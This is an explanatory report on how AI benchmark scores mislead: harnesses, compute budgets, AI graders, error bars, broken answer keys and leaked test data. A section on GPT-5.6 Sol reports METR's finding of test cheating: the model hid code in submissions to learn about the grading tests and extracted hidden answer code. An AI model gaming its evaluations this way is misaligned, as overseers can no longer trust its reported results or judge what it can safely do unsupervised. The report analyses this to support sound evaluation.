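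ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison between companies, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games using it. Both positions are reasonable because the two scores have different uses. The 62.7% is the score to use when comparing Astra with other models on the Standard harness, including Sol, which scored 7.8%. The 99.9% is more useful to a developer who plans to build on OpenAI's software with these features on.

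Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and so credited the new model with a gain that came partly from the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that TNW had made this mistake too. It also reported that a harness from Nvidia raised Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so the effect isn't limited to OpenAI. A gain from a harness can be as valuable as a gain from a model if the buyer also gets the harness.

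Comparisons with people need the same care. Humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. The association can't learn much about repair messages from either of Astra's scores, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

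### Attempts and computing budget

A harness also limits how long a model can work and how many answers it can submit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) relaxed both limits for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run, ten to a thousand times the usual budget. The models could submit up to 999 answers.

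Scores on FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) kept rising well past the usual token budgets. Scores on some other benchmarks rose less with the extra tokens. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, so a test with a tight budget can understate progress.

In half the runs, the model got feedback on whether each answer was correct, and the run stopped at the first fully correct one. In the other half, it got only confirmation that its answer had been saved. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. A score with feedback resembles pass@k, so it is a poor guide for the housing association, which has no automatic way to check answers.

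McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish a curve of scores at different budgets instead of a single number. This makes sense for safety questions, because a well-funded attacker can pay for more tokens. A buyer mostly needs the point on the curve that matches its own budget. For example, a buyer that wants to sort repair requests won't benefit from a model that overtakes its rival only after five million tokens per message.

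### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of cheating

METR measures agents by their time horizon, the length of software task that an agent completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. The horizon is not how long the agent itself can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR sometimes also gives a shorter horizon for 80% success.

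METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same kind of harness. METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

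| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, but the 11.3 hours is the one to compare with its results for other models, because it follows METR's usual rule of counting a cheat as a failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put that figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's. The figure may well understate what Sol can do, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. But the rule is sensible for someone deciding whether to leave the model unsupervised, because a model that cheats hasn't done the work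 as asked.

Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the remaining tasks are no longer a fair sample of the original ones. The resulting estimate is 71 hours, but the upper end of its interval is more than five years of full-time work. The estimate therefore mainly shows how little can be concluded from the remaining data.

If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often Sol gets past the grader by any means. That could interest a security team, but it would badly mislead the housing association. Suppose an agent has to book plumbers, and the test checks only whether the record contains the word "confirmed". An agent that types "confirmed" without contacting anyone would get full marks and leave the tenant without a plumber.

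The harness matters here too. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how much a model cheats. It concluded, based partly on OpenAI's benchmark results and the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks.

### AI graders

A program can check a multiple-choice letter or run code against a set of tests, although the tests and answer keys can be wrong. Free-text answers are harder to mark, and evaluators often use another language model to mark them.

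In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 and human experts to choose the better of two answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when it judged its own answers than when people judged them, and Claude-v1's was about 25% higher, but the team had too little data to establish that the models favored their own answers. These figures describe 2023 models, so they aren't evidence for or against the reliability of a current grader.

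Agreement on which answer is better also doesn't show that a grader can recognize a wrong answer to a hard question. McFadyen and colleagues needed an AI grader for only two of their seven benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and the medical benchmark HealthBench, and used GPT-4o-mini for both. On HealthBench, it marked answers against criteria that physicians designed for each conversation. Such criteria probably make grading less subjective than an open question about quality would, but the grader can still misapply them.

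Small grader errors can inflate a score when a model gets many attempts. Suppose a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers, and a run counts as a success once the grader accepts any answer. A model that submits one wrong answer has a 1% chance of undeserved credit. If it submits fifty wrong answers and the grader's errors are independent, the chance is about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

Grading errors that favour one model are worse than errors that affect all models equally. Two models might each mark 84% of the repair messages correctly and explain their marks. If one writes so fluently that the grader accepts 30% of its mistakes, but only 5% of the other's, the fluent model gains a four-point lead (0.25 × 16%) without being more accurate. A grader that wrongly rejected the same number of good answers from each model would leave them tied.

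A published score should therefore name the grader, include its instructions, and report how often people agreed with it on a sample of the same answers. As with the manager's trial, finding no disagreements means little unless the sample is fairly large.

### Who ran the test

Developers know best how to get good results from their models, but they can also try several settings and publish the most flattering result. Outside testing helps, but the testers aren't always fully independent. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change its conclusions. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

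Published numbers can change as well. TNW, citing Fortune, reported that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra launch post after publishing it. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score for a competitor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. A draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The live post gave 99.99%, close to ARC Prize's 99.9% at high effort.

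Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version, harness and grading are still changing. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a figure. That would make it easier to tell honest corrections from attempts to find a better number. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that Astra's system card didn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much of a difference in scores might be due to chance.

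### Whether the difference exceeds chance

Even with identical settings, one model can outscore another because the test happened to include questions that suited it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For a score *p* on *n* questions marked right or wrong, it is

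SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin. Suppose the old model gets 178 of 198 questions right (89.9%) and the new one gets 184 (92.9%), a gap of 3.0 points. Their standard errors are about 2.1 and 1.8 points. If the only information available is the two scores, the standard error of the gap is

SE(gap) = √(SE(old)² + SE(new)²) ≈ 2.8 points,

and the margin is about 5.5 points. The plausible range runs from the new model being 2.5 points worse to its being 8.5 points better.

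Because both models answered the same questions, a paired comparison can do better, as in the manager's trial. Give the new model +1 for each question that only it got right, −1 for each that only the old model got right, and 0 for the rest. If they disagree on 14 questions, the new model must have won 10 and lost 4 to finish six ahead. The standard error is then

SE(paired) ≈ √((14/198 − (6/198)²)/198) ≈ 1.9 points,

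which gives a margin of about 3.7 points. The range is now −0.7 to 6.7 points. It still includes zero, so the test doesn't establish that the new model is better, although it leans that way.

Whether the gap exceeds its margin of error depends on how many questions the models disagreed on, which readers can't work out from the two scores alone. If the models had disagreed on only six questions and the new one had answered all six correctly, the gap would still be 3.0 points, but the margin would be only 2.4. Miller therefore recommends publishing the paired differences and their standard errors alongside the scores.

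He shows what can go wrong without them by inventing two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought looks like the better choice because it scores higher on two of three benchmarks, though its leads of 3.1 points on a coding test and 2.7 on a multilingual maths test could both be chance. The only clear result is Galleon's 2.5-point lead on 5,000 maths problems, which has a range of 1.2 to 3.8.

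The multilingual test's 2,500 questions are 250 questions translated into several languages. A model that fails a question in English will often fail it in Spanish too, so the translations don't count as separate evidence. Miller corrects for this by treating related questions as a cluster. With real results from Anthropic's models, the correction raised the standard error on this test from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, it tripled the standard error. Ten repair messages about the same broken boiler, or repeated runs of one question, would need the same correction.

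Miller's formulas assume that the average score varies from sample to sample roughly along a bell curve. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this assumption, which works well for thousands of independent questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to using the formulas on small tests. They simulated tests for models whose true ability they knew, and counted how often each method's range included it. With 100 questions, ranges that should have included the true ability 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

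The formula fails when a model gets everything right. For the manager's twenty successes out of twenty, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so the margin is zero and the model appears perfect. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which is an adjusted formula from 1927, or a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely. Both put the model's true accuracy between about 84% and 100%.

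With 198 questions, the choice of formula matters much less for a single score. The ordinary formula gives the old model a range of 85.7% to 94.1%, and Wilson's gives 84.9% to 93.4%. Paired comparisons can still go wrong at this size because they depend on the few questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If there had been eight such questions and the new model had been right on seven, the ordinary margin would be 2.8 points, and the 3.0-point gap would appear to exceed chance. But two equally good models would split eight questions at least that unevenly about 7% of the time. For small paired tests, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing.

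Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierMat*, show that this kind of reporting is practical for current models. On their benchmark of 330 materials research problems, they state each model's reasoning setting, switch off tools unless they say otherwise, and score answers with a fixed rule that gives half credit for an incomplete but otherwise correct set of choices. GPT-6 Astra scores 53.7% (range 48.9% to 58.4%) and GPT-6 Sol scores 51.4%. A paired test finds no significant difference between them, so the researchers call the order unresolved. Astra's lead over the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scores 47.6%, is statistically significant.

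Astra also comes first among five general-purpose models in 97% of the researchers' 10,000 random resamplings of the problems, just short of the 97.5% or so needed for significance in a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. The highest overall score, 55.4%, falls within Astra's range and belongs to a small model that Chen's team adapted to materials science. Because the same team built the benchmark, an outside test on new problems would be better evidence that the adaptation works.

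## Checking whether the benchmark can still show a gain

Miller's error bars cover the uncertainty from which questions a test happens to include, but they are calculated as if the answer key were correct. Real keys contain mistakes. A few mistakes matter little when the best models score 60% or 70%, but when the best models score close to 100%, mistakes in the key can account for most of the remaining differences between them, and the test can no longer show which model is better.

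### How a test runs out of room

Suppose the two repair managers marked 10 of their 200 messages wrongly, such as recording "water dripping near the fuse box" as "can wait". A model that judged every message correctly would disagree with the answer key on those ten and score 95%, and a model could score higher only by matching some of the wrong marks.

Now suppose one model scores 94% and another scores 96%. The second must have repeated at least two of the managers' mistakes. There are only two possible marks, so any model that matches a wrong key is also wrong. The 94% model could be right on anything from 89% to 99% of the messages, and the 96% model on anything from 91% to 99%, so the model with the higher score could be eight points less accurate.

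The last few points below the ceiling still matter to users. A move from 90% to 95% halves the failures. If the association gets 100 messages a week, it would see five wrong marks instead of ten. An agent that has to get twenty steps right in a row would finish 36% of the time instead of 12%, assuming independent errors.

Wrong answer keys hide part of that improvement. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong on a test with numerical answers, where a model is unlikely to match a wrong key by accident. An increase in true accuracy from 90% to 95% halves the failures, but the scores would be about 85.5% and 90.3%, so failures would seem to fall by only a third. An increase from 98% to 99% also halves the failures, but they would seem to fall by only 14%.

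Even if the answer key has no errors, each further halving of the failure rate is harder to detect. If the rate falls from 10% to 5%, a benchmark needs about 210 questions for the gap between two separate scores to exceed its 95% margin of error. If it falls from 2% to 1%, the benchmark needs about 1,130 questions. At those sizes, a test would still detect the improvement only about half the time.

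### How quickly models have used up hard tests

Researchers were already worried about saturation before the *State of AI Report* 2023. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli, who helped steer Stanford's annual AI Index, said most benchmarks had reached 80–90% accuracy and had little room left to improve. On ImageNet, a test of image recognition, the best result had risen by only 0.1 percentage points in a year. She also said ChatGPT did well on some benchmarks but still gave wrong answers when people used it.

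Harder tests followed, and models have used up some of them very quickly.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | About 5%, July 2025, original 50 problems | 97.6%, September 2026, corrected set |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 3%, May 2025 | 95.0%, September 2026, OpenAI's own table |
| SWE-bench Pro (changes to real software projects) | 23.3% | 80.3%, eight months later |

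The FrontierMath scores come from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and the SWE-bench Pro scores come from OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. According to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety added SWE-bench Pro to its dashboard as a replacement because models were approaching the ceiling of the previous test.

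*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies saturation across 60 text benchmarks. It distinguishes saturation from stagnation, where the top models have similar scores below the highest score that seems achievable, and a new kind of model might still score higher.

Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

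S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / SE(gap).

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root when they calculate the standard error, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. On the 200 repair messages, top scores ranging from 93% to 96% would give an index of about 0.88, which they class as high.

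Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. That count depends heavily on their use of the square root of the number of questions. With 10,000 questions, the same three-point gap would be more than nine ordinary standard errors wide, yet the index would still be about 0.42, or "moderate". When they used the full number of questions instead, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, but only 18% kept the same saturation class. The study is therefore better evidence of how the benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

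The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those less than two years old to 55% among those over five, but the trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula used to measure saturation. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit. The team found documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, in 40 of the 60.

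### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of original problems written and checked by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer.

Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, at first greatly underestimated the benchmark's errors. In a second review of a random sample, about 1 in 20 problems needed correcting. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI reported that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI planned a thorough human review before publishing new scores.

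The corrected version came out on 12 June 2026. According to the changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, the team corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The first reviewers probably missed so many because checking such a problem properly can take nearly as long as solving it.

In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, so the 5% and the 97.6% come from different versions of the test. But the correction can't explain most of the rise. Even if the best model of July 2025 had solved all 19 faulty problems and received no credit for them, adding that credit would have raised its score to only about 43%.

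A better model could hardly score higher on Tier 4, because GPT-6 Astra has already scored 97.6%. Epoch AI normally scores models on the 41 Tier 4 problems it keeps private, and 97.6% matches 40 out of 41. The Wilson interval for that result runs from 87% to almost 100%. QbitAI reported that Astra later solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

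Wrong answer keys don't necessarily change which model ranks first. Epoch AI reported higher scores and broadly similar rankings after FrontierMath was corrected, in an announcement reposted in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Models with widely separated scores can lose points on the same bad questions and stay in the same order.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

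OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July it published an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. In each task, a model must add a feature or make another change to a software project, and it succeeds if its code passes a set of hidden tests.

An automatic filter first examined the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the project's code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

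The faults can raise or lower scores. Some tests reject working code because it doesn't follow a detail the instructions never mentioned. Some instructions leave out a requirement or point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little, so they accept incomplete work. The engineers chose this last fault as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

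About 23% to 25% of tasks have faults other than lenient tests that can make good work fail. If no model could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75% to 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some tasks that OpenAI considers broken. It might have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code or seen the original solutions. A high score on this benchmark is hard to interpret until someone finds out how the model passed them.

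The engineers reviewed only the tasks the filter flagged, so they could have missed faults in the others. OpenAI also competes on this benchmark. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is fairly close to the 23–25% above, though the two audits used different definitions.

### Half the airline tasks in τ-bench

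τ-bench tests agents on customer service. A language model plays the customer, while the agent looks up records, follows a company policy and makes changes to a database. Faulty tasks in this benchmark have made agents look much worse than they are.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from its successor, τ²-bench. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations and know the total cost of their other upcoming flights. The remaining two cost $402 and $306, so the agent gave the total as $708. It also made every required database change correctly. The agent failed the task because the answer key listed the total as $1,628, which included the reservations the customer had just asked to cancel.

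*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked the tasks separately in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* and found errors in 25. Nine of these had answer keys that conflicted with the airline policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

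To find the errors, Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that stronger agents failed relatively often. They gave language models the full record of each attempt and asked whether the attempt deserved to pass, without revealing the official result. Then they checked each task by hand.

Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. On average, an agent succeeded in all five attempts on about 10.4 of the original 50 tasks, and 10 of those were among the 25 sound ones, so agents rarely passed a faulty task all five times.

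Part of that rise was predictable, because anyone who looks for faults among failed tasks will mostly remove failures. So the hand check matters, because without it the team could have removed tasks that were hard but fair.

### Finding bad questions from the pattern of answers

Hand-checking thousands of questions is expensive. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use a method from educational testing to decide which questions experts should check first. They begin with an assumption behind most leaderboards, that a model's total score sums up its ability. If so, the chance that a model answers a question correctly follows the Rasch model:

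P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

This is the same kind of curve that Arena uses, with a question in place of the opponent. A stronger model should be more likely than a weaker one to answer each question correctly. Models that answer one sound question correctly should therefore tend to do better on any other sound question.

The managers' mistake about the fuse box would break this pattern. The best models would mark the message "urgent" and lose the point, while weak models that missed the danger would gain it, so results on that message would correlate negatively with results on the others. Truong and colleagues calculate each question's average correlation with all the rest and send the most suspicious questions to experts.

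They tried this on nine benchmarks, and experts checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those questions had real faults. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), a news article about the work, presents the 84% as the result across all nine. It also says the team examined thousands of benchmarks and found as many as 5% of them invalid, but in the paper the 5% refers to questions in one benchmark, GSM8K.

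Some faults were in the grading. For a GSM8K question about the total cost of some popsicles and ice cream bars, the grading program accepted the correct answer written as "$7" but rejected it written as "$7.00". The team checked the first 100 GSM8K questions and found faults in about 30, nearly all of them grading problems of this kind.

The method requires data that few buyers could collect, since Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organizations. It can also flag a fair question that needs a skill the rest of the test doesn't. If every model fails a question, perhaps because the answer key is wrong, the method has no pattern to analyse. Searching for tasks that nearly all models fail, as Kirgis and colleagues did, finds those questions.

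### A shallow test or a real ability

Models may score near the ceiling because the test was shallow, perhaps covering only the easy part of a job or allowing shortcuts, or because they have learned to do what it tests. Akhtar and colleagues accept that saturation can be good news in the second case. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues claim that robustness rises as models master a task. If they are right, models that have mastered what the benchmark tests should also have become more robust at it.

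Testing a model on new questions of the same kind and difficulty is probably the best way to tell whether its high score reflects mastery. A model that has learned to recognize emergencies should do about as well on 200 new messages, while one that had only learned to spot the word "leak" or memorized the old answers would score lower. If a few scattered mistakes remain after someone has corrected the answer key, they are consistent with mastery. But if all five of a model's remaining mistakes involve gas, it has a dangerous gap that its 97.5% score doesn't show.

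A gain that no longer shows on one benchmark can still show on another. Chen and colleagues compared their adapted model with the ordinary version of the same model on MaScQA, a set of 650 materials science questions from a graduate entrance exam. The adapted model scored 94.8% and the ordinary one 94.9%. On the team's own research benchmark, FrontierMat, the adapted model led by 18.7 points.

Both explanations fit this case. The two models probably know the exam material, and the exam is too shallow to show which one better predicts the results of real experiments. The 18.7-point gap doesn't mean either model's exam score was undeserved.

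The evidence from FrontierMath Tier 4 favours a real gain in ability. Astra solved nearly all the problems, which Epoch AI had corrected and mostly kept private. But the benchmark covers only problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath's development and has access to some of the problems. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI says OpenAI owns the 300 questions it commissioned and can see the solutions to all but 50.

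SWE-bench Pro's 80.3% is harder to judge because some of it came from broken tasks. The rise from 23.3% is too large for lenient tests alone to explain, but we can't tell from the audit how much of the rise came from better programming.

### What a harder test leaves unmeasured

Replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one makes it possible to rank the best models again, but it doesn't show whether they are dependable on the old tasks. Suppose the association retires its 200 messages and collects 200 difficult ones, with photographs and two faults at once, and the new model scores 70%. The managers now know more about how the model handles difficult messages, but they still don't know whether it gets an ordinary message about a burst pipe wrong once in a hundred times or once in a thousand.

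If all 5,200 messages a year were that simple, a 1% failure rate would mean about 52 mistakes and a 0.1% rate about five. The old test was too small to tell these rates apart, since even ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 successes in a row.

Correcting the answer keys may not improve every measure of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues compared agents on the full set of τ-bench airline tasks and on the 26 sound ones. On the sound tasks, every agent was more accurate and the agents' stated confidence generally matched their results better, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. One reason may be that an agent fails an impossible task every time, which counts as perfectly consistent.

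An old benchmark can become useful again if someone cleans up its bad questions. Vendrow and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that had come to seem too easy for the best models. When models all score near the maximum, a few bad questions can decide their ranking. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the revision and second from the top after it.

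The association can do the same on a small scale. The managers should re-mark every message where the best model's answer differs from the key, without seeing either answer. They should also re-mark a random sample of the messages where the two match, because both may be wrong. Then they can add several hundred ordinary messages to the corrected set, rerun it with every new version, and count the failures instead of reporting a percentage.

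## Checking whether the answers had leaked

A corrected answer key helps only if the models haven't already seen it. The association's new model may have scored 90% instead of 84% because it judges repairs better, or because it had already seen some of the 200 messages, which is called contamination. Answers can reach a model by several routes, some much easier to detect than others.

### How answers reach a model

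Answers leak most directly through the training data. Companies collect much of this data from the web, where most benchmarks are posted, often in many copies. A model trained on a question and its answer may be able to recall the answer without working it out.

Training data can also contain near-copies, such as a translated exam question, a forum thread about the solution, or release notes describing the bug fix that a coding test asks for. A filter that searches for the test's exact wording will miss all of these.

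A developer can also train a model on the same narrow type of task as a test without using any of the test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing", and uses "benchleaking" for training on the test questions themselves. Benchmaxxing a model on thousands of repair messages from other landlords would probably make it more useful to the association, but its higher score would be poor evidence that it had improved at any other task.

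Finally, an agent can find the answers during the test. The association could easily cause this by accident if it lets the agent read tenants' records. If a record shows that a plumber came out at midnight after the message arrived, the agent can tell that the message was urgent. The agent won't have this clue when it handles a new message, because nobody has responded to it yet.

### How much a leak can add

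Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's questions have leaked, and a model answers all of those correctly but only 60% of the others. If *f* is the leaked share and *a* is the model's true accuracy, its score is

*s* = *f* + (1 − *f*)*a* = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68.

The model appears to be 68% accurate when it is really 60% accurate, assuming the leaked questions were neither easier nor harder than the rest. The same leak would add only one point to the score of a model that is really 95% accurate.

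Leaks don't always favour the newer model. If two models with true accuracies of 60% and 70% have both seen the same fifth of the questions and get all of those right, they score 68% and 76%, which shrinks the gap from 10 points to 8. If two models are equally good but only one has seen the leaked questions, that one scores higher.

By the same formula, memory alone could explain a rise from *a* to *s* only if the leaked share were (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a*). For the association's rise from 84% to 90%, that share is 37.5%, or 75 of the 200 messages, so a handful of leaked messages could account for only a small part of the gain.

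### Searching for the text

The simplest check is to search the training data for long runs of words from the test. Developers often do this to remove contaminated documents before training. Outsiders rarely can, because most companies keep their training data private. The search misses reworded test questions, and it can flag harmless matches, such as when a law question and a training document both quote the same statute.

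*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compared text to flag possibly leaked questions, and flagged 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions. The team tested mostly older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and used only public interfaces, so a flag means that a model could have seen the question, not that it did. Philosophy had the highest rate of any subject, at 66.7%. That is probably six questions out of nine, since 513 questions spread evenly over MMLU's 57 subjects would give nine each.

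The team also replaced the direct wording of 100 questions with indirect references, and accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points. Models that had memorized the original wording would show a drop like this, but so would models that found the indirect version harder to understand.

### Asking the model to recite the test

Another check hides part of a question, such as one of the options in a multiple-choice question, and asks the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three correctly filled in the missing option much less often on newly generated problems than on three existing benchmarks. The team suspects that patterns in some of the new problems still made guessing possible. For example, if the visible options are 2, 4 and 8, a model can guess 16 without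 having seen the question before.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a stricter version that leaves little room for guessing. The team tested base models, which have learned from large amounts of text but haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered to see whether it would produce other questions from the same test.

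After solving one problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order with their official solutions, including the misspelling "examble". A question counted as leaked only if the model's output matched its text, any answer options and the official answer. By that rule, 96.3% of HumanEval had leaked to ERNIE, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

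The team then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked question marked wrong. Across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. But marking a question wrong because a model can recite it assumes the model couldn't have solved it otherwise. In the earlier example, this rule would turn the inflated 68% into 48%, well below the true 60%.

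Accuracy on the questions the model didn't recite is a better estimate of its ability. The last column below gives this accuracy for ERNIE, calculated from the published figures.

| Benchmark | Share recited | Ordinary score | Recited questions marked wrong | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | About 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | About 97% |
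| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (six problems) |

ERNIE did almost as well on the questions it didn't recite. Perhaps it could have solved most of the test without training on it. Or it may have trained on the remaining questions too without memorizing them word for word, which seems likely for a model that can recite 96% of a test. Either way, its original scores aren't reliable evidence that it was better than the other three models, and the recalculated scores don't show that it was worse.

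A model can also pass this check despite having trained on the answers. ERNIE's leakage rate was only 6.1% on HumanEval+, which reuses HumanEval's problems with more thorough tests. The rate was lower than on HumanEval probably because HumanEval+ rewrote the official solutions, so reproducing an original solution no longer counts as a match.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

A model's training data ends at a date called its cutoff. If the model does well on questions published before that date and much worse on later ones, it may have memorized the earlier ones. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used a related check, comparing models with different cutoffs on questions about companies' annual reports.

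The later questions may be harder. If the association's model has a cutoff at the end of August, the later messages will include far more broken boilers, which may be harder to deal with. Testing an older model, whose training ended before any of the messages arrived, would help to separate the effect of harder messages from that of memory. Suppose the older model's score falls from 70% on the early messages to 64% on the late ones, while the new model's falls from 90% to 80%. About six points of the new model's drop are then probably due to harder messages, and the other four might be due to memory.

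Training cutoffs are also an imprecise way to rule out leaks. Companies keep training models after collecting most of the text, so a model may have seen later material, and a question published after the cutoff may be copied from an old textbook.

### GSM1k, a fresh copy of a maths test

Writing a new test of the same kind and difficulty avoids many of these issues, but it is a lot of work. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their employer, Scale AI, had people write new problems without help from language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out those where the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team kept 1,205 of them so that the sizes of the answers would match those in GSM8K, and called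 the result GSM1k.

The team checked that the two tests were equally hard. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both.

Some newer models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The largest drop was 8 percentage points, the same gap as in the example where a fifth of the questions had leaked. For a model scoring around 70%, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3.6 points between tests of these sizes. The Phi and Mistral families showed drops at almost every model size. The frontier models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

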